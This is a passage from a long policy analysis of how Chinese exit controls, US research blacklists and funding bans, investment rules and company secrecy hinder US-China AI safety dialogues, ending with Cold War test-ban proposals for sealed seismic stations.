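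This pattern would worsen the AI dialogues' shortage of engineers. If China lets policy scholars travel but keeps company engineers at home, the dialogues will continue to have people who can reach officials but too few who can explain why a test fails. Bloomberg suggests that, under the travel restrictions, ambitious Chinese researchers may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Future participants who left early may know less about Chinese companies, and those who stayed may know fewer Americans.

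The restrictions do make a Chinese researcher's attendance at a foreign meeting more informative. In 2023 a DeepSeek engineer at a foreign workshop might have been there on his own initiative. If the approval requirement is now as widespread as Bloomberg reports, his presence in 2026 would suggest that someone in the Chinese government thought the conversation was worth having. American participants would have reason to listen carefully to him and to remember that he may have instructions.

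### Proposals from people who cannot leave

Exit control, like a visa refusal, does little to stop a Chinese researcher from stating a proposal, as long as it contains no state secrets or controlled technology. The Americans will hear the idea, but may have nobody in the room who can answer questions about it.

Moving a meeting to a third country avoids the need for an American visa but not for Chinese exit approval. Holding it in Hong Kong does not help staff whose employers treat a trip there like one abroad. Chinese participants need no exit permission for a meeting in Beijing or Shanghai, so this may be the only kind of meeting that company engineers can attend in person, though they may still need their employer's consent to meet foreigners. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have already met in both cities, so this is a practical option for organisers who want Chinese engineers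 to take part.

Joint tests raise the same problem, but for longer stays abroad. A Chinese engineer who needs approval for a three-day conference will probably find it hard to get approval for six months in an American laboratory, because her government would worry about what she might reveal and whether she would come back. If her family also needs permission to travel, she may not want to go. If the test needs only a published model, the partners could each run it in their own country and compare results.

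Official control can help foreign ideas reach the government. A Soviet delegate had to report to the academy and sometimes to the party, so an American idea could reach officials even if he had no personal influence. Chinese academics who travel on official business also usually report to their institutions, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s account suggests that some company researchers have to brief the authorities directly. An official could learn about a safety proposal from a briefing meant to detect leaks. Whether he acts on it depends on whether his job is only to guard secrets or also to recommend policy.

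## Blacklists, research funding and pressure from Congress

An American professor can lawfully write a safety paper with a colleague in Harbin if they intend to publish it, because export law exempts open research. But if the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for her work, the paper may now put her grant at risk. Several federal departments keep lists of foreign organisations they consider security risks. Most began as limits on trade, contracts or investment, but research agencies and members of Congress now use them to decide whom American scientists may work with.

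### What the lists forbid

The University of California, San Francisco warns its researchers that the lists are based on different laws and impose different restrictions. Five of the lists matter most for AI.

| List | Department | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Exports to listed organisations of goods, software and technology covered by the export rules, without a licence |
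| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | Treasury | Almost all dealings with those listed, including services |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies list | Treasury | Americans' trading in the companies' shares |
| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | Pentagon contracts with "Chinese military companies" |
| Section 1286 list | Pentagon | Pentagon funding for open research with listed institutions, unless the department grants a waiver |

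Only the SDN list comes close to forbidding all contact. The Harbin Institute of Technology has been on the Entity List since 2020, but Americans may still discuss published work with its staff and write papers with them. The 1260H list can also affect what a laboratory buys. In *Updated DoD/DoW §1260H List*, Michigan State University told researchers that Pentagon-funded projects must stop using listed companies' equipment and services, including equipment they already own. The list's June 2026 update added about 188 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu.

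### From a trade list to a ban on co-authors

On 8 July 2026 NSF published notice NSF 26-022, which announced that its grants would no longer support collaboration with organisations on certain lists. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts twelve of them. A rule about exports can then become a ban on a joint paper in four steps:

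1. The Commerce Department puts a Chinese university on the Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled equipment.
2. A professor there and an American professor begin a paper that they mean to publish. Their drafts fall outside the export rules, and they need no licence.
3. NSF makes it a condition of its grants that projects do not involve anyone on the list.
4. The American professor certifies that she will comply when she applies for a grant. If she then writes the paper as part of her NSF project, she breaks the terms of the grant, although she has broken no export rule.

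NSF previously weighed the risks of a collaboration against its benefits. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, describes the new policy as a full ban that also covers the institutions' employees. Senior researchers on a grant may not hold a post at a listed organisation or take research money from one during the grant. NSF intended to apply the policy from 1 October 2026.

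The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* points out that the ban on working with employees of listed institutions covers former students and postdoctoral researchers who later join one. If a Chinese graduate who helped design a safety test takes a job at a listed university, her old supervisor can't continue the work with her on an NSF grant.

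Accounts differ on how much of Chinese science the ban covers. *Science* magazine, as quoted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, described it as "nearly all Chinese research institutions", while Rochester mentions only "a significant number". The first description is probably too strong as a count, since China has about 3,000 universities and colleges, but the lists do include hundreds of leading universities, laboratories and other organisations. They also include AI companies. Alibaba is on the 1260H list, one of the twelve, so an NSF-funded project can't include the engineers who build its Qwen models.

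As Ohio State describes the policy, the ban on collaboration applies to NSF-funded projects, so a professor could still work with a listed colleague on a project funded by a foundation. In practice, she would have to keep that project separate from her NSF work. A doctoral student on an NSF stipend couldn't help with the foundation project during paid hours, and a computer bought for the NSF project couldn't be used for it.

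### The Pentagon audits

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, tightened its funding rules earlier in 2026. In August it went further and ordered 30 universities to audit their existing links with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with organisations associated with rebranded Confucius Institutes, the Chinese state's language and culture centres. It gave them until 31 August to report back and end "problematic partnerships", or lose eligibility for future federal research funding.

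Hollingsworth (2026) reports in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* that an unnamed official identified Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins as among the 30. The list had 130 institutions at that point, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'*.

On 19 October the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had dealt with the relationships it had identified. It reported more than 80 "termination-related actions", though people often summarise the result as more than 80 collaborations ended. *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, uses almost those words. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) explains that the actions included precautionary terminations involving organisations that were not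 on the list.

The total is therefore a poor measure of how much research stopped. Ending a dormant agreement could count as an action, just as closing a joint laboratory could, and the Pentagon did not say how many of the 80 concerned AI. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, told Hollingsworth that most of its members had moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions in the years after the first list came out.

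### The SIRA Act

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the China committee, wants to apply the same ban to every federal agency. On 19 May he introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), known as the SIRA Act. Senator Jim Banks had introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), five days earlier. Both bills went to committee, and on 19 October Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass the act.

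The bill forbids the use of federal research money for any "research collaboration" with an organisation on a restricted list or a person associated with such an organisation. The House version names fourteen lists and adds any other list that the president or certain cabinet members draw up for similar reasons. Its definition of collaboration covers joint projects, co-authorship, data sharing, access to software, visiting appointments and joint supervision of students. These activities count only if they are part of a federally funded award.

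A strict reading of "access to software" could cause problems for American safety researchers who download Qwen's published weights to run experiments. A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), exempts the use of data and software that anyone can lawfully obtain. This June draft, which would have added the SIRA text to the annual defence bill, also exempts papers with 25 or more co-authors or ten or more institutions. A typical AI safety paper has fewer of both, so it would remain covered.

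An agency could waive the ban if the work served a specific aim in science, public health or national security that couldn't reasonably be achieved without the listed partner. Work on a safety measure that both governments would have to adopt meets these conditions unusually well, since Americans can't check on their own whether it suits Chinese systems. But the agency would have to send Congress the recipient's name and the reasons for the waiver within 30 days. An official might hesitate to sign a waiver for work with a Chinese AI laboratory, knowing that Moolenaar's committee would probably read it.

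### The committee's case

Moolenaar mainly argues that the government should be consistent. If it has decided that a Chinese institution supports the Chinese military, he sees no reason for taxpayers to pay for research with that institution. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) found that the Pentagon still allowed researchers it funded to work with companies on its own 1260H list, which the committee said made the list "functionally meaningless".

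The committee's staff found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese collaborators. More than 700 of these involved organisations tied to China's defence research and industry. The subjects included AI, cyber warfare and hypersonic flight.

Besides counting papers, the committee obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering about a twelve-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had also worked on Pentagon-funded research. According to the document, the partnership helped China develop new materials for advanced weapons.

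The allegations about AI are less detailed. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Moolenaar wrote to NSF in March 2026 that University of Washington researchers had published papers on AI and other subjects with scientists embedded in the Chinese military. In October the committee released more than 700 pages of records from NSF's investigators. The Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) says the records document repeated failures to tell funders about Chinese appointments and pay.

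The paper count shows that such collaboration was common, but not what the Chinese military gained from it. Chinese engineers could have read the same results in a journal. The NSF records show that some researchers lied or left things out, which the disclosure rules already forbid. The materials case is stronger evidence of harm, because twelve years of joint work can pass on skills that no journal article contains. If the Chinese document is accurate, it undermines the claim that open collaboration is harmless, but it doesn't show that a blanket ban would work better than refusing the few collaborations that resemble the materials case.

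### The replies

The universities replied most fully in October 2025, when they opposed the SAFE Research Act, an earlier and harsher Moolenaar bill. The act would have applied to a researcher's collaborations over the previous five years, and the House had included it in its version of the defence bill. AAU and APLU (2025), two associations of research universities, objected that it would cover nearly every agreement with any university in China and would punish scientists for papers they had already written. They also argued that joint work lets Americans see where China is ahead, and that ending it "foists a blindfold" on the United States. They quoted Pentagon guidance from that August that the benefits of open research greatly outweighed any security gained by controlling it.

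Two publishers' associations, STM and AAP (2025), complained that the bill treated a joint publication as presumptive evidence of collaboration with a hostile entity. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said the bill contradicted exemptions in existing law. The head of the Asian American Scholar Forum warned that the bill would again treat Asian Americans as "perpetual foreigners". Congress left the bill out of the final defence act and instead, according to AIP, extended for a year a provision that discourages Pentagon funding for research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions.

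Not all of these objections apply to the SIRA Act, which has no five-year look-back and covers only federally funded work. The objection that Americans would know less about Chinese research applies equally. It is stronger for AI than for many fields, because Chinese laboratories publish the best open-weight models and American safety researchers learn a lot from studying them.

China has objected too. *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper under China's science ministry, calls the NSF plan a "so-called" research security policy. Beijing is an interested party, since its own rules also limit what Chinese researchers may share.

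### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, an AI conference, applied a blacklist more broadly than the law required. NeurIPS papers count heavily towards jobs and promotions in the United States and China, so the mistake affected far more people than a similar mistake over a research grant would have.

- **Mid-March.** NeurIPS added a rule to its handbook for 2026 submissions. The foundation that runs the conference is American, and it said it could not provide services such as peer review and publication to institutions under US sanctions. A link in the handbook led to a government search tool that covered many more organisations than the SDN list, including Huawei.
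- **Around 26 March.** The China Association for Science and Technology said that it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would not count 2026 NeurIPS papers as achievements when it assessed funding applications. The China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to withhold papers and to stop reviewing for the conference.
- **Around 27 March.** NeurIPS apologised and narrowed the rule. It said that the link had gone further than the law required, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers.

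NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* still bars papers from anyone on the SDN list, and from anyone the conference reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with someone on it. The conference will consider submissions from "Non-SDN" institutions, which include Huawei and most of the Chinese universities on other lists. The page mistakenly places the sanctions office in the State Department rather than the Treasury. Conference organisers are not sanctions specialists, and a wrong link had excluded thousands of researchers for about a week.

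The remaining ban may still be stricter than necessary. In 2004 the Treasury decided that IEEE, an engineering society, could review and edit papers from Iran without a licence. But that decision concerned a country under embargo, not individually listed organisations, so NeurIPS has some reason to be careful.

The Chinese boycott worked quickly because NeurIPS needs Chinese authors and reviewers. An AI safety dialogue with twenty participants has no such bargaining power.

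### How Congress treated earlier channels

Congress has put pressure on scientists' contacts with a rival before. It discouraged the Pugwash conferences, helped end an exchange between nuclear laboratories and allowed cooperation in space only if it was told in advance.

The pressure on Pugwash came from the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee. Linus Pauling, the chemist whom the State Department had refused a passport in 1952, had signed the 1955 appeal that led to Pugwash. In 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In June 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd, who opposed a test ban, summoned him and demanded to know who had helped collect the signatures. Pauling refused to say because he thought his helpers might suffer for it. He refused again that October, risking prison for contempt of Congress, and the subcommittee dropped the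 matter.

The following year the subcommittee's staff published their hostile analysis of Pugwash. The senators had not passed a law or cut any grants, and the conference held its first American meetings that September, in Vermont. The subcommittee may have discouraged some scientists who depended on government contracts or clearances, but nobody can count those who stayed away. Pauling was in a position to resist because he was already a Nobel laureate, while a young physicist might have decided that attending a conference wasn't worth the risk of a subpoena.

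The exchange between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories was more technical, and Congress damaged it more. From the mid-1990s, scientists from the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, worked with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. They discussed how to guard and account for nuclear material and how to verify a test ban. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. The Chinese academy had been on the Entity List since 1997, but the listing covered exports and did not stop American government scientists from working with it.

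In a report published in May 1999, a House committee under Christopher Cox said that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, and described scientific exchanges as an opportunity for Chinese intelligence. Scholars at Stanford responded in December that the report contained factual errors and conclusions its evidence did not support. By then the exchange had stopped, and Congress had restricted visits to the laboratories by people from sensitive countries until officials could certify that better security was in place.

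Besides the Cox report, another cause was the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May, which led Beijing to suspend several kinds of security talks. It is hard to say whether the exchange would have survived either event alone. The two countries did not hold another joint demonstration of nuclear security equipment until 2005. Joint laboratory work takes longer to restart than a suspended working group, which can meet again within weeks, because laboratories that stop testing together lose the staff, permits and agreements that made the tests possible.

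The third case is the Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf, which Congress first passed in 2011 and has renewed in annual spending laws. It bars NASA from spending its money on bilateral work with China. IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research* notes that it also binds researchers whom NASA funds. Congress later allowed exceptions if NASA first consults the FBI and then certifies, before the work begins, that it will not pass on sensitive technology. NASA has used this procedure to exchange some data with China's space agency, including orbital data that helped keep their Mars spacecraft apart.

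Compliance seems to have been uneven. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026) identifies hundreds of NASA-supported research outputs with Chinese partners, far more than there were certifications. Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) says the committee especially criticized universities for not checking. But a paper with authors from several countries may not count as bilateral, so the totals do not show how many researchers broke the law.

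The amendment also covered the White House science office, which spent about $3,500 on a US-China dialogue on innovation policy in May 2011. The Government Accountability Office concluded that this spending was illegal. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress could not stop the president from choosing who conducts his diplomacy. That argument would help to protect official AI talks, but not a professor at a Track II meeting.

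### Has Congress gone after AI safety dialogues?

There is no public sign that it has. The SIRA Act, the NSF notice and the Pentagon's order all concern research funding, and none singles out dialogues. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked whether a British AI governance organisation should have registered as a foreign agent, but he was worried about European influence on American regulation, not about talks with China.

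The lists include institutions that take part in AI safety work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted the March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List a year later. In January 2025 the department had also listed Zhipu, a Beijing company that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. The government listed both for suspected military connections, not for their safety work. Americans may still attend meetings the academy hosts, but they need a licence to give it controlled technology, and those with NSF grants should not treat such meetings as part of a funded project.

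A congressional committee could investigate a dialogue without any new law. The dialogue brings together Americans who know about advanced AI and Chinese experts with access to their government, and a hostile committee could describe it much as Senate staff described Pugwash in 1961. Organisers could answer such an inquiry more easily if they kept a public list of participants and funders, though the list might make some Chinese participants less willing to come.

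### Caution beyond the law

Institutions often restrict contact more than the law requires. NeurIPS did so in 2026, and IEEE had made a similar mistake in 2019, when it stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers because the company had joined the Entity List. IEEE reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rule. In 2013 managers at a NASA research centre cited the Wolf Amendment when they turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on the Kepler space telescope. Some American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf then wrote to NASA that his amendment did not apply to individuals at a multinational meeting, and NASA let the Chinese astronomers reapply.

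All three institutions changed course because people complained publicly. When a university lawyer privately advises a professor to leave a Chinese colleague off a paper, there is usually no public decision for anyone to challenge or reverse.

Universities also have more to lose by allowing a prohibited collaboration, which may bring a lawsuit and a congressional letter, than by forbidding a harmless one, which loses them one paper. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) warns that every new grant condition exposes universities to the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue over false statements to the government. Damages can be three times the government's loss. Officials encourage caution too. When the Pentagon announced its audit results, it praised seven universities for going beyond "minimum compliance".

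Breaking a legal ban carries much heavier penalties than breaking a condition of funding. Someone who deals with an SDN or exports controlled technology without a licence can go to prison. A researcher who works with a colleague in breach of an NSF condition may lose her grant, and her university may have to pay damages, but working with the same colleague on private money is not an offence. A dialogue organiser who mistakes a funding condition for a legal ban may exclude people whom anyone can legally meet.

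### Where a proposal still gets through

None of these measures stops an American from sharing a safety proposal with Chinese experts, even those whose employers are blacklisted, by publishing it or presenting it at a meeting funded by a foundation. The measures also do little to stop the proposal from reaching officials, who do not need a research grant to read it or to hear about it from someone who attended.

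The restrictions hinder revision more, particularly at universities. Export law restricts academics less than company staff, but the funding rules apply mostly to academics. An NSF-funded professor can still listen to a Harbin engineer's objections at a privately funded workshop. If his suggestions improve the method enough to make him a co-author, she has to keep the paper out of her NSF project.

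Joint testing is the hardest step to preserve. It needs shared data, computers and students' time, which federal grants often pay for and each of which the SIRA Act lists. Each side could run a published test on its own, but closer cooperation would require the American side to find private money and a partner that appears on none of the lists. AI companies have the money and do not depend on NSF, but their investors, their lawyers and the government limit what they may do with a Chinese partner.

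## Investment limits and the rules of AI companies

An American AI company could pay for a safety test with a Chinese partner without any federal grant. No investment rule would apply if each company paid for its own half of the test, but the US Treasury might forbid the deal if the American company bought a stake in its partner or the two set up a jointly owned laboratory.

### What comes with the money

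Investors usually provide more than money. A venture capital firm that buys a large stake in a start-up often gets a seat on its board, learns about its technical plans and introduces its founders to engineers at other companies. A corporate investor may also set up a joint laboratory, lend staff and let both teams work on the same code. When one company is American and the other Chinese, their researchers then meet regularly without needing a conference.

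American officials restricted investment partly because of these connections. President Biden's executive order of August 2023 cited the "intangible benefits" that accompany American capital, such as managerial help and access to networks of talent. Safety proposals could also reach Chinese companies through these connections. An American director of a Chinese start-up could ask why it doesn't run a safety test that American companies use, and its engineers would have to answer.

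### What the Treasury bars

The current rule, the US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), took effect on 2 January 2025 as Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. How it applies to an AI investment depends on what the Chinese company's system is for and how much computing power went into training it. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much simpler and stricter version.

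| What the Chinese company develops | Current rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A system intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Barred | Barred |
| A system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences | Barred | Barred |
| A less heavily trained system that used more than 10^23 operations, or one intended for cybersecurity tools or controlling robots | Allowed, but the investor must tell the Treasury within 30 days of completion | Barred |
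| Any other AI system | Allowed | Barred |

Figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its V3 model imply that training took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Based on that model alone, an investor in DeepSeek would have had to report the deal but not abandon it.

The current rule exempts publicly traded shares, index funds and small passive stakes in investment funds. It also lets an American parent company keep financing operations that its Chinese subsidiary began before 2025. Investors in shares or funds lose the exemption if the deal gives them more influence than a minority shareholder normally has. A pension fund can therefore hold Alibaba shares, but an investor who wants a say in what a company's researchers do may need to report the deal or abandon it.

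The proposal would implement the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which became law in December 2025. The act covers more countries and, according to Mondaq's *US law will widen constraints on outbound investments*, more kinds of deal, including loans and property leases. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) explains that the Treasury must issue final regulations by 13 March 2027 and that the current rule applies until they take effect.

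A proposed US Treasury rule would bar investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules*, 2026). The proposal calls these "super intelligence systems" because President Trump renamed AI in a September 2026 executive order (Stan, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, 2026). The ban would cover only investments above $50,000 and would still exempt stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the proposal discriminatory and warned of countermeasures (The Straits Times, *China urges US to halt proposed expansion of outbound investment curbs*, 2026). The Treasury is accepting comments until 7 December.

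The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, separately reviews foreign investment in American businesses. It can impose conditions on a deal or refer it to the president, who can block it. A 2018 law also lets CFIUS review some investments that don't give the foreign investor control, if the American business has critical technology or sensitive personal data.

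These investment rules have no direct legal effect on an unpaid expert dialogue. The Treasury's rule applies only when an American makes a covered transaction with a covered foreign person, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US outbound investment regulations* sets out, and talking to a Chinese engineer or paying for his hotel room is not an investment. When the Treasury first described the programme in 2023, it said that it did not expect to cover research collaborations between universities. However, if an American and a Chinese company formed a joint venture to develop a testing system they had discussed at a dialogue, that might be a covered transaction.

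### Manus

China has its own reasons to block American investment. Manus, a start-up that Chinese founders began in Beijing, makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding. In 2025 the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in its parent company, and the US Treasury began to investigate whether the deal broke the new rule. Manus moved its China-based staff to Singapore that summer and cut dozens of jobs. In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would close its Chinese operations.

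Those promises might have reassured Washington, but many Chinese academics took them to mean that China was losing valuable technology to a rival. The commerce ministry opened an inquiry in January 2026. In March the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the purchase. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*).

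The NDRC used a security review system for foreign investment that had existed since 2021. Beijing had never publicly used the system before, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. The NDRC's one-sentence order gave no reasons. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, infers that officials still considered Manus Chinese because its technology, founders and much of its data came from China. Zhou also suggests that transferring the technology to Meta may have required an export licence.

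By then the two companies' engineers were working together. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, says Meta had described the teams as "deeply integrated". Stan (2026) reports that in June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems while Manus's founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus said it would operate independently again.

Three days before the order, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private companies to refuse American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. Unnamed sources said the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun were among them, and that regulators had decided on similar limits for ByteDance, which owns TikTok. An American investor may therefore need Chinese approval for a deal that US rules allow, and those rules will allow few such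 deals if the Treasury adopts its proposal.

Later Chinese rules affect people more directly. According to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026), regulations that took effect in mid-2026 allow officials to review sending technical experts abroad or training people there, and prohibit companies from passing on restricted technology in these ways. A Chinese company that wanted to lend two engineers to a safety project in Singapore might need approval even if both engineers were free to travel.

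### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

In 1998 Microsoft opened a Beijing research laboratory, now called Microsoft Research Asia, that connected Chinese and American AI researchers for two decades. In 2015 four of its researchers published residual networks, a way of training much deeper neural networks. Most large AI models still use it in some form. Of the four, Kaiming He later became a professor at MIT and Xiangyu Zhang became chief scientist at StepFun. Other alumni of the laboratory hold senior positions at DeepSeek, according to *Microsoft retreats in China*, an August 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard.

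Participants in a dialogue spend a few days together each year. The researchers in Beijing, by contrast, had an American employer, worked with colleagues in the United States and could settle a technical disagreement by running the experiment. They also knew the people who later ran Chinese AI companies because they had shared an office.

Microsoft has gradually limited what the laboratory can do. It kept researchers in China off the small teams that had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, according to tech4sn's *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024), a copy of a New York Times report. It also restricted their work on facial recognition and synthetic media, and stopped the laboratory from hiring or working with researchers from universities tied to the Chinese military.

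Microsoft considered closing the laboratory but decided to keep it and move some of its best people abroad. Microsoft Research Asia now also has laboratories in Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore. In 2024 the company offered about 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries. Only about a third accepted, two sources told Reuters, and many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and companies instead.

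Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing still exists, but it no longer gives Chinese researchers the same access to the company's most advanced work. Those who moved abroad can still work with American colleagues, though they may lose touch with developments inside Chinese companies. The change is due partly to export controls and partly to Microsoft's own caution, since no law required the company to exclude everyone at a Chinese site from a project just because some of the technology might be sensitive.

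### What companies forbid on their own account

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms headquartered in China or another country it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese-owned laboratory in Singapore may therefore be unable to use Claude for a safety experiment even though no export rule forbids it. However, Reuters found that Microsoft sells Chinese businesses access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

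Companies have commercial and security reasons for these limits. American developers accuse Chinese rivals of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A safety test can look like distillation, because the tester may also send a model thousands of carefully chosen questions and save the replies. An American partner could ask the questions and share only the scores, but the Chinese partner would then have to trust those scores. Americans have much less trouble testing Chinese models, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

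Such policies can also affect the companies' own staff. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese AI researcher who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, cited Anthropic's statements about China as one reason for leaving. His case does not show that other Chinese researchers feel the same. Chinese researchers at American companies are among the people best placed to explain each country's AI industry to the other.

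An employee invited to a dialogue also owes her employer a duty of confidentiality. Track II participants often meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule protects an engineer from being quoted by name, but gives her no right to disclose her employer's secrets. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but not those who tell a foreign scientist instead.

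Deliberate theft carries severe penalties. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI computing systems while he was involved with Chinese companies. An engineer who has read about the case may decide to say less at a workshop than the law allows, even though an honest remark is very different from copying confidential files.

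Organisers can reduce the problem by sending companies the questions several weeks ahead. An engineer's managers, export lawyers and security staff can then agree on what she may say, and perhaps release an unpublished result for the meeting. But if a Chinese participant finds an unexpected flaw, the engineer may have to consult her company and reply at the next meeting.

### Government secrets and company secrets

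Contractors managed the American nuclear weapons laboratories for the government. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore, and a subsidiary of AT&T's manufacturing arm ran Sandia. The Atomic Energy Act barred patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. When officials decided to tell the Soviet Union about PALs, no company could object that it was losing a product. The Soviet state owned its laboratories.

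An American president has less control over an AI company's secrets. The government can make sharing them easier by issuing an export licence, or harder, as the Commerce Department did with its letter to Anthropic in June 2026. But it can't easily force a company to share them. Federal employees can go to prison for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority. In 1984, in a case brought by the chemical company Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. A proposal based on unpublished work may therefore need the company's consent as well as the government's.

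Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also own much of the relevant knowledge. Beijing has more ways to pressure them, as the Manus order showed, but they also have reasons to keep their methods from competitors. A proposal that reveals how both countries' best systems work could need four approvals instead of the two that a nuclear proposal needed.

Knowledge is also more scattered than it was in the Cold War. The American government could ask its weapons laboratories whether a safety device would suit the whole stockpile. An engineer at OpenAI usually can't say whether a test would work on Google's unreleased models, because Google is a competitor. Companies can still exchange some secrets when they see a common interest. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of American AI developers, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities,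 but no Chinese developer belongs to the group.

### Which steps need a company's consent

Investment rules do not stop anyone from stating a proposal, but company secrecy can if the idea comes from unpublished work. The employer may still release the general idea and keep the details secret.

Revision is affected more, because an engineer who knows how a test performs on the newest models may need her employer's permission to explain this. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory has also declined, leaving fewer people who know how both countries' companies work and can spot a misunderstanding.

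Joint testing requires the most from companies, since they control the models, the computers and the staff. Partners can avoid the investment rules by signing an ordinary research contract instead of setting up a joint business, but they still have to follow the export rules and persuade both companies to take part.

Company rules hardly affect the delivery of a proposal to officials once it is public. They may even help, because officials are likely to ask AI companies whether a measure would work. Officials will get a better answer if a company's engineers have already tested the proposal and its managers are willing to defend it than if it comes from academics alone.

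## How technical proposals crossed during the Cold War

American and Soviet scientists managed to pass technical proposals to each other despite secrecy rules, the need for travel permission, and suspicious officials, though they had no company lawyers to persuade. How far a proposal got depended on what the scientists had to leave out, who supported them, and whether both governments already wanted something from the subject.

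### Sealed boxes and the test ban of 1963

A government that agrees to stop nuclear tests wants to know whether its rival has stopped too. An explosion in the atmosphere leaves radioactive debris that drifts abroad, but an underground explosion mainly produces seismic waves, much like those of a small earthquake. In August 1958 experts from eight countries estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look the same as an underground explosion of about five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some of these doubtful events, while Soviet officials thought the inspectors would be spies.

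In September 1962, at the Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested putting automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", inside the countries that had agreed to the ban. The scheme worked roughly as follows:

1. Technicians install a seismometer, a clock and a recorder in a sealed container in an earthquake zone.
2. The station runs without foreign staff.
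3. At intervals, the host country sends the sealed records to an international commission, which checks for tampering.
4. Analysts compare the records with those from stations abroad. An explosion at first pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. A nearby instrument picks up this first movement more clearly than a distant one.

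The boxes could not settle every case, but they would leave fewer events for inspectors to visit.

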